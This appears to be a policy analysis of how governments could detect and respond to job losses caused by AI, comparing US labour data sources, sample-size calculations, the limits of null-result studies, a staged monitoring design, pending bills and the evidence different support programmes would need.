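More states are asking employers about AI's role in layoffs. Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026 and cover layoffs connected to AI or other new technology. California's governor signed a law on September 30 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law takes effect in July 2027 and also requires the state to publish quarterly summaries of technological displacement. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same, so the law still won't cover smaller layoffs.

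New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Reports on hiring could cover people who never got a job, who don't appear in layoff notices. In late August the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

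U.S. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, both businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department about layoffs connected to AI, and the department would publish a report on them. Representatives from both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Both bills were still pending in early December, according to Giella. A national rule would make answers from different states comparable, but employers would be as reluctant to answer as they are with New York's checkbox unless the law defined an AI-related layoff and someone checked the answers. An employer's purchases of AI software, and whether it advertised the same jobs again, would be harder to misreport than its motives.

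A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would let people collect unemployment benefits for up to 52 weeks, twice as long as now, after a sharp rise in unemployment, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Workers would not have to prove that AI took their jobs. But if unemployment rose by two percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and stayed the same for everyone else, the overall rate would rise by only 0.4 points, which might not be enough to trigger the extra benefits.

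## Which designs could detect harm in time to act

Unemployment benefits set a practical deadline for detecting harm from AI. Most states pay them for up to 26 weeks, so someone who files a claim in January 2027 runs out of benefits in July. Evidence that arrives later can still improve retraining programs and help the next group of workers, but too late to extend that person's benefits.

The table compares the main data sources by speed and by what they record. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) describes most of the US government sources.

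| Data | How often | Delay | Occupation | Follows the person | Employer | AI use | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (CPS) | Monthly | Weeks | Yes | Up to 16 months, unless they move | No | No | Movers; most people in any one occupation |
| Unemployment claims | Weekly; monthly by AI exposure in California | Days to weeks | Yes, as the claimant reports it | While they claim | Yes, in state files | No | People who do not or cannot claim |
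| Layoff notices | As employers file them | None; 60 to 90 days ahead | Varies | No | Yes | A question in a few states | Small layoffs, remote workers, contractors |
| Wage records | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months | A few states | Yes | Yes | No | Self-employed people and contractors |
| Payroll company (ADP) | Monthly | About 2 months | About 70% of records | While a client employs them | Yes, anonymized | No | Everyone at other employers |
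| Employer survey of occupations (OEWS) | Yearly, pooling 3 years | About a year | Yes | No | In confidential files | No | Self-employed people |
| Job turnover survey (JOLTS) | Monthly | Over a month | No | No | In confidential files | No | Self-employed people |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every 2 weeks | Weeks | No | No | In confidential files | Yes or no | Individual workers |
| Annual Business Survey | Yearly | A year or more | No | No | In confidential files | In more detail, some years | Individual workers |
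| Tax data | Yearly | 1 to 2 years | No | Yes | Yes | No | People with unreported income |
| Danish registers with a chatbot survey | Monthly | Over a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People who left exposed work before the survey |

No single US source records workers' occupations, follows them over time and shows their employers' AI use. The two Census Bureau business surveys that cover AI contain no information on individual workers, and Beech points out that nobody routinely links the businesses' answers to wage records, although the bureau holds both.

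### How many workers a study needs

Suppose that 6 percent of workers normally lose their jobs each quarter and that AI raises this to 7 percent in an exposed group. A researcher compares that group with a similar unexposed one. The number of workers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* is 0.06 and *p₂* is 0.07. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, which means that if the two groups really had the same rate, the study would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, so that it would find a real rise of this size four times out of five. The squared term is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.1215 and the denominator is 0.0001, so the study needs about 9,500 workers in each group.

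The same formula, solved for the difference between the rates, gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of workers needed. AI exposure scores make the effect smaller because they mix workers whose employers use AI with workers whose employers don't. If only a fifth of the exposed workers have employers that adopted AI, and only their rate rises from 6 to 7 percent, the rate for the whole group rises to 6.2 percent. Detecting that rise would take about 225,000 workers in each group, compared with 9,500 if the researcher knew which employers had adopted AI.

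The formula assumes that one worker's job loss says nothing about another's. But workers in the same occupation share shocks. When home sales fall, mortgage clerks lose their jobs all over the country at once. If these shocks move an occupation's quarterly rate up or down by a typical amount *s* (a standard deviation), and each group contains *G* occupations, then

smallest detectable rise ≈ 2.8 × √( [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / *n* + 2*s*² / *G* )

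Adding workers shrinks the first term but not the second. With 40 occupations in each group and shocks of one percentage point, the study needs about 15,700 workers per group instead of 9,500. With shocks of 1.7 points, no number of workers is enough.

The CPS, the monthly household survey, includes about 60,000 employed people, of whom 12,000 are in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Interviewers question only a quarter of those 12,000 again exactly three months later, which leaves 3,000. Pooling three consecutive starting months gives 9,000. The table compares this with a state whose records cover 3 million workers and a hypothetical US register covering 150 million. Both are assumed to record occupations.

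| Data | Workers in each group | Smallest detectable rise, no shared shocks | With shocks of 1.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly survey, one month's starters | 3,000 | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Monthly survey, three months pooled | 9,000 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points |
| State records | 600,000 | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| National register | 30 million | 0.02 points | 1.1 points |

A register with 50 times as many people as the state's records would do no better at comparing exposed with unexposed occupations. The survey figures are also optimistic, because some households drop out between interviews. The survey is much less able to detect changes in a single state. In California, which has about a ninth of US jobs, one month's starters would include only about 330 exposed workers, and the quarterly rate would have to double from 6 to 12 percent for the survey to usually detect the change.

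Real claims data also reflect shocks that affect many workers at once. If claims were independent of one another, chance would typically move a monthly count of 50,000 by about 220, and a three-month average would move less. The California tracker's average fell by 700 in October 2026, and the lab that runs it considered this normal.

Large registers help mainly by letting researchers compare workers in the same occupation at firms that did and did not adopt AI. A shock to the occupation affects both groups and cancels out. Employers also have shocks of their own, but these average out better because there are many more employers than occupations. With 2,000 employers in each group, 20 workers at each, and employer shocks as large as 5 points, the smallest detectable rise is about 0.7 points.

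### What the null results leave open

Many studies of occupations have found no clear fall in employment where AI exposure is high. Meng and Chen (revised November 2026) work out how much job loss those studies could have missed.

They start with what workers report. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent. An hour of AI use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour of work. Meng and Chen distribute the AI hours across occupations in proportion to observed exposure, and assume that employment responds like this:

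change in log employment = −*q* × share of work time done with AI

If employers turned all the time saved into lower employment, which Meng and Chen call full conversion, *q* would be about 0.36. They then reran two published comparisons on CPS data and used the most pessimistic end of each confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) to calculate the largest *q* consistent with that comparison. They also ran a new regression on 686 occupations in the government's employer survey (OEWS).

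| Comparison | Largest *q* the data allow | *q* under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab design, early 2022 to early 2026 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar design, late 2022 to early 2025 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Employer survey, May 2022 to May 2025 | 0.54 to 0.63 | 0.35 |

None of the three rules out full conversion. In the Budget Lab comparison, employment grew 1.3 log points faster in the more exposed occupations than in the others, but the confidence interval ran from 5.0 points slower to 7.6 points faster. Full conversion would have lowered relative employment in the more exposed occupations by roughly 4.6 points, which is just inside the interval.

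If the assumptions hold, the null results rule out larger losses. All three comparisons should have detected the effect if employers had cut two jobs for every job's worth of time saved. This is somewhat reassuring, but the benchmark uses time savings reported by people who still have jobs. An AI system that replaces a whole call center leaves no workers there to report time savings, so displacement could be larger than if employers turned all the reported savings into job cuts.

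The assumption that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure is also doubtful. When Meng and Chen compared 22 broad occupation groups, AI hours rose with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as they had assumed. They treat this result as descriptive because group averages do not establish how hours vary between individual occupations. But if the true relationship is that weak, exposed and unexposed occupations differ much less in AI use than they assumed, and the data would allow a *q* about four times as large.

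For the employer survey to rule out full conversion, its margin of error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent, which normally takes four to eight times as many observations. The regression already covers 686 occupations, and there are not thousands more to add. The test would become more sensitive if AI use grew, because full conversion would then imply larger job losses, which are easier to detect.

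Unemployment rates are even less sensitive to past job losses. Meng and Chen assume that 45 percent of unemployed people leave unemployment each month, by finding a job or giving up the search. In their scenario, the number of people unemployed in an average month equals only 2.8 percent of all the jobs lost since November 2022. A study comparing unemployment rates could therefore miss many job losses spread over several years.

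### Cause and recovery take longer

A rise in job loss is the quickest harm to detect. A large jump can show up in unemployment claims within weeks, and in the household survey within two or three quarters if it affects a broad group. Establishing whether AI caused the rise takes a year or more, because researchers need to know when each employer adopted AI and have several quarters of data before and after adoption. Finding out whether displaced workers recover takes at least two years. In the Pennsylvania study, their earnings were still improving in the third year after the layoff.

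Researchers can measure whether people who lost jobs exposed to AI have recovered without knowing why each person was laid off. An agency that waits for proof of what caused the layoffs before it starts following workers would lose a year or more of information about how they are doing.

### False alarms and rules set in advance

An agency that checks claims every month will see apparent rises that mean nothing. A test at the 5 percent level gives a false result one time in 20, so the chance of at least one in a year of independent monthly checks is

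1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

About half of these results would be apparent falls, but the chance of at least one false rise in a year is still 26 percent. If the agency checks 22 occupation groups separately, it should expect six or seven false rises a year. Three-month averages make the results harder to interpret because consecutive averages share two months of data, so one unusual month can look like a trend.

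The agency could set a stricter standard by dividing the 5 percent across the 12 monthly checks and testing each at about 0.4 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent, but finding a rise from 6 to 7 percent would then take about 16,700 workers in each group instead of 9,500. Requiring two high readings in a row also reduces false alarms but delays detection by a month or more. Fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look at the data, but not if it releases billions of dollars.

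These rules only work if the agency sets them before it sees the data. Suppose an analyst can choose among five exposure scores, two age ranges and two starting dates, which makes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and AI had no effect, there would still be a 64 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level. The comparisons overlap in practice, so the chance is lower, but an analyst can usually still find a version that matches what they expected, whether that is harm or no effect.

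Meng and Chen's own paper illustrates the problem. They acknowledge that they chose some of their rules after seeing the results. One version of the Budget Lab calculation, which removes the trend from 2015 to 2019, at first seemed to rule out full conversion. It no longer did after they increased the number of random resamples behind the estimate from 499 to almost 2 million. The final bound is 0.38, just above the benchmark of 0.36, so a small technical choice was enough to reverse the conclusion.

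The exposure categories that BLS published in August 2026 could serve as fixed comparison groups, because analysts could not redraw them. The categories will go out of date as AI improves, but BLS could publish new ones alongside the old ones for a few years so that a change in the groups doesn't look like a change in the labor market. The agency should also announce in advance which earlier years it will use to check for pre-trends, and count claims per worker in each occupation as well as the number of claims.

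### A staged design

Several data sources could be used in sequence, since none is both fast and complete. An unusual rise in unemployment claims would be the first warning. The state would then follow the same claimants in wage records two, four and eight quarters later, while the Census Bureau compared employers that had adopted AI with those that hadn't. Results for people who file claims in the first quarter of 2027 would arrive roughly as follows.

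| Results available | Data | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2027 | Claims for January to March 2027 | Whether claims from exposed occupations passed the threshold |
| Early 2028 | Wage records, two quarters later | Who is working again, and for how much |
| Summer 2028 | Wage records, four quarters later | How people are doing after benefits have run out |
| Summer 2029 | Wage records, eight quarters later | How large the lasting loss is likely to be |

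Only the claims data arrive before July 2027, when the January claimants' benefits end. The later dates assume the usual four-to-six-month lag for the national files. The state receives employers' reports sooner and could produce its own figures a few months earlier.

#### The alarm

Unemployment claims miss many people. Beech cites a BLS estimate that most unemployed people in 2022 did not apply for benefits, and notes that some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down. This matters less for detecting a rise in job losses than for counting them, provided that the share of people who claim stays steady. If that share rises from 50 to 55 percent because the state improves its website, claims rise by 10 percent with no extra layoffs. A household survey could check for this once a year by asking people who lost jobs whether they applied.

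The occupation data are another weak point because claimants report their own occupations. A state whose employers also report occupations could compare the two sets of reports and estimate how often they disagree. States also collect different information about claimants, so a national alarm would first need common definitions.

#### Following the claimants

The same state agency usually holds both claims and wage records, and both identify people by Social Security number, so linking them is technically simple. Federal rules make these records confidential but allow states to share them with public officials and their contractors under written agreements. Each state makes its own arrangements, so a national study might need dozens of agreements. The Census Bureau already receives wage records from the states every quarter and could use them to find claimants who had moved to another state.

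Finding a suitable comparison group is harder. States know claimants' occupations, but most don't know the occupations of people who kept their jobs. Comparing exposed claimants with other claimants would show whether one group recovers more slowly, but not how much either group lost. To measure the loss, researchers would have to use the event-study method described earlier to compare claimants with people in the same industry who had similar past earnings and kept their jobs.

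Detecting a change in earnings requires fewer people than detecting a change in job loss. If quarterly earnings have a standard deviation of $8,000, a study with about 1,000 people in each group would usually detect a difference of $1,000 a quarter. California receives about 50,000 unemployment claims a month from highly exposed occupations, so even fairly narrow groups would be large enough. Shocks that affect many people in a group at once would increase the number needed here too.

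Wage records would still miss freelancers. Tax data include contractors' income, but Beech estimates that they take one to two years to become ready for research. Results that include self-employment would therefore come well after those from wage records, probably in 2030 or later for the eight-quarter check.

#### Linking layoffs to AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most frequently updated source on which employers use AI. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every 12 weeks, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In principle, the bureau could match these answers to its linked worker and employer records. The National Academies report that researchers have already combined the Annual Business Survey with worker-level data at the bureau,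 so the main obstacles are priorities, access and the survey questions.

The survey asks whether a business uses AI but not how much or for what. When the bureau widened its question to AI in any business function in November 2025, the share answering yes rose from about 10 to about 18 percent, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). A firm that had used AI in its personnel department since 2024 would first answer yes in late 2025, so a study that treated the first "yes" as the start date would place many adoptions in the wrong year. A September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" could cause another break in the data if the new term reaches the questionnaire and respondents understand it differently.

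By October 2026, 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49, so researchers would have to compare firms of similar size. A yes-or-no question about whether firms use AI will also become less useful as adoption spreads, because few large non-adopters will be left for comparison. Asking whether AI now does tasks that employees did a year ago would still distinguish between firms.

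Federal law allows the Census Bureau to use individual answers only for statistics. It could publish a finding that layoffs rose by 2 percentage points at firms that adopted AI, but it could not tell a state which claimants had worked at those firms. No one could use the results to decide whether a particular person qualifies for help.

#### A separate track for entrants

The alarm would miss people who never got a job, because they do not file claims. Researchers could also follow each year's graduates and school leavers in wage records from the quarter after they finish, using the cohort comparison described earlier for people who graduate in recessions. They could check each cohort after two, four and eight quarters, as they would with the claimants.

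Alaska already does something similar. *The case for enhanced wage records* (Evermore and Raderman, 2026) reports that the University of Alaska sends student records to the state's unemployment insurance agency, which matches them to wage records that include occupations. Federal student privacy law limits what colleges can share without consent, but has exceptions for some research and for evaluating education programs.

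A study would need about 4,200 graduates from each class, a manageable number, to detect a fall from 60 to 57 percent in the share who find jobs in their field. A study of AI would need more graduates because it would have to compare majors as well as classes, and researchers would need to set each major's exposure score before the students graduate. States that can link school records to earnings could also track young people who don't go to college, grouping them by the high school they left.

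### Proposals to improve the data

Adding occupation to wage records would help at almost every stage. Evermore and Raderman approached officials in 16 states thought to collect extra details such as job title, hours or location, and found that in six the collection was more limited than expected or did not exist. Alaska has collected occupations since the 1980s. Officials in states that added them more recently complained that some employers gave every worker the same code. A hospital, for example, might list its nurses and cleaners as doctors. Some states are considering asking for job titles instead and having software assign the codes.

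Money and legal authority are also problems. States that pay for the collection out of federal administrative funds cannot always require employers to answer, and those funds have fallen by a third since the mid-2000s after adjusting for inflation. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too* adds that states' formats may not be compatible, which makes reporting harder for companies that operate in several states. Payroll software companies also object to the differing formats. A House appropriations draft for fiscal year 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop common standards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). A state that began collecting occupations in 2027 would have no records from before ChatGPT, but it would have a baseline for measuring the effects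 of later AI systems.

Surveys of workers could change sooner. Congress directed BLS in the 2026 budget to track AI's effects on jobs, and nine senators from both parties wrote to the agencies that spring asking for better data. The foundation proposes adding three monthly questions to the CPS: whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. By linking each person's answers across months, researchers could see whether people who said their employer provided AI were more likely to be out of work a month later. The questions would not identify workers replaced by a system they never used, and they would not solve the problem of sample size.

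Interviews for the next National Longitudinal Survey of Youth will start in 2027, and the foundation urges BLS to add AI questions before then, since interviewers were already testing the questionnaire in 2026. The survey would follow a new generation for decades, so it could eventually show whether early careers recover, but it would give no warning in the next few years.

Several bills would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026) would require a monthly employer survey of hiring, quits and layoffs by occupation. It was introduced on June 10 and sent to committee. It would also add questions about AI-related changes in hiring and separations to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, with quarterly results. So far the Census Bureau has asked firms about AI's effect on their headcount only twice, in the winters of 2023–24 and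 2025–26. The bill would also require an annual report that overlays the survey's industry-level results on other labor data. This would show whether layoffs rose in industries that use more AI, but not whether they rose at the firms that use it.

The foundation doubts that a monthly employer survey is the right way to collect occupation data. Only about 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the existing turnover survey each month, and asking them to report the occupation and pay for every hire and departure could cause more of them to stop responding. It prefers wage records, although their delay makes them better for measuring harm than for warning of it early.

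The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) would require the Labor Department to monitor how workers move between jobs affected by AI, and employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At a July 2026 hearing, where the bill's sponsors were still seeking support, the economist Liya Palagashvili urged Congress to link businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported. The attribution step needs that link. Another pending bill, S. 4476, would set up a framework for AI companies to share anonymized, aggregated data on how people use their products. Such data could improve exposure scores but would not identify the employers of people who lost their jobs.

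The Labor Department has turned to private companies for data on AI and jobs. "The government does not have the data," Keith Sonderling of the department said in August 2026, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The department is building an AI workforce hub, which President Trump's AI Action Plan called for in July 2025, and FedScoop reported that it would include private data never shared before. The *AI Workforce Hub* website lists 41 founding partners that have promised to share data, including LinkedIn, Indeed, Microsoft and OpenAI. Axios also reported that the Federal Reserve had set up a task force on new data sources.

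These companies could supply information within days that government surveys take months to collect. But they choose what to share, their customers are not a random sample of workers, and some sell the technology whose effects the hub is meant to measure. Payroll and hiring platforms would be the most useful partners if they could link their records to data on AI adoption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposed data-sharing agreements with both AI developers and payroll companies. Learning whether displaced workers recover would still require linking these data to wage records.

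In December 2026 a task force run by the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and the chipmaker Nvidia proposed a data partnership led by the Labor Department and operated by BLS. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* recommends linking data from industry, states and schools where feasible and publishing continuous indicators. The recommendations are not government policy and have no confirmed public funding, as EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) noted.

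### How much proof a policy needs

The task force also recommends setting labor-market thresholds in advance and automatically expanding support for workers when the data cross them. Claims data arrive fast enough for that, and a false alarm would have a limited cost if the extra help went only to people who had lost their jobs. Offering longer benefits, job-search help and training to anyone laid off requires evidence that workers need support, but not that AI is responsible.

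Programs that help only people displaced by AI need much more evidence. The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in the 1960s for workers who lost jobs to imports. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, which decided whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for, and that any successor should put speed first. Linking layoffs to AI would be harder than linking them to trade, because customs records track imports but there is often no public record of an employer's use of AI.

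Suppose 10,000 people in a state lose jobs exposed to AI, AI caused 3,000 of the losses, and help costs $5,000 a person. Helping everyone costs $50 million and reaches all 3,000. If a program requires proof that AI caused the loss, and only 30 percent of the 3,000 can provide it, the program helps 900 people and costs $4.5 million plus the expense of judging claims. Requiring proof saves money but leaves out 2,100 of the people the program was designed for. Helping the 7,000 whose losses AI did not cause would not be waste in the same sense as fraud, since they lost their jobs too, but taxpayers might prefer to spend the money on people with larger losses.

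A program could avoid this tradeoff by basing help on outcomes. Wage insurance, for example, pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The payments would go to workers whose earnings had not recovered instead of to whole occupations. An agency would still need individual wage records to calculate the payments, but it would not need to know the reason for each layoff. Wage insurance would not help people who never find another job.

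GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends exploring an automation adjustment program that could expand or shrink with the effects on workers. Group-level evidence would be enough to set its size. If the Census Bureau found that firms adopting AI accounted for a quarter of the rise in layoffs, Congress could use that figure to decide how much to spend without identifying the affected workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) goes further, arguing that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now.

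Policies that impose costs on employers need the strongest evidence. A tax on AI systems that replace workers would discourage useful technology if AI did not cause the layoffs, so it needs results like those from the attribution step, preferably repeated in several industries. Penalizing a company for a particular layoff would require evidence about that company's decision, such as its contracts, its job advertisements and the work its former employees did, rather than statistics about other firms.
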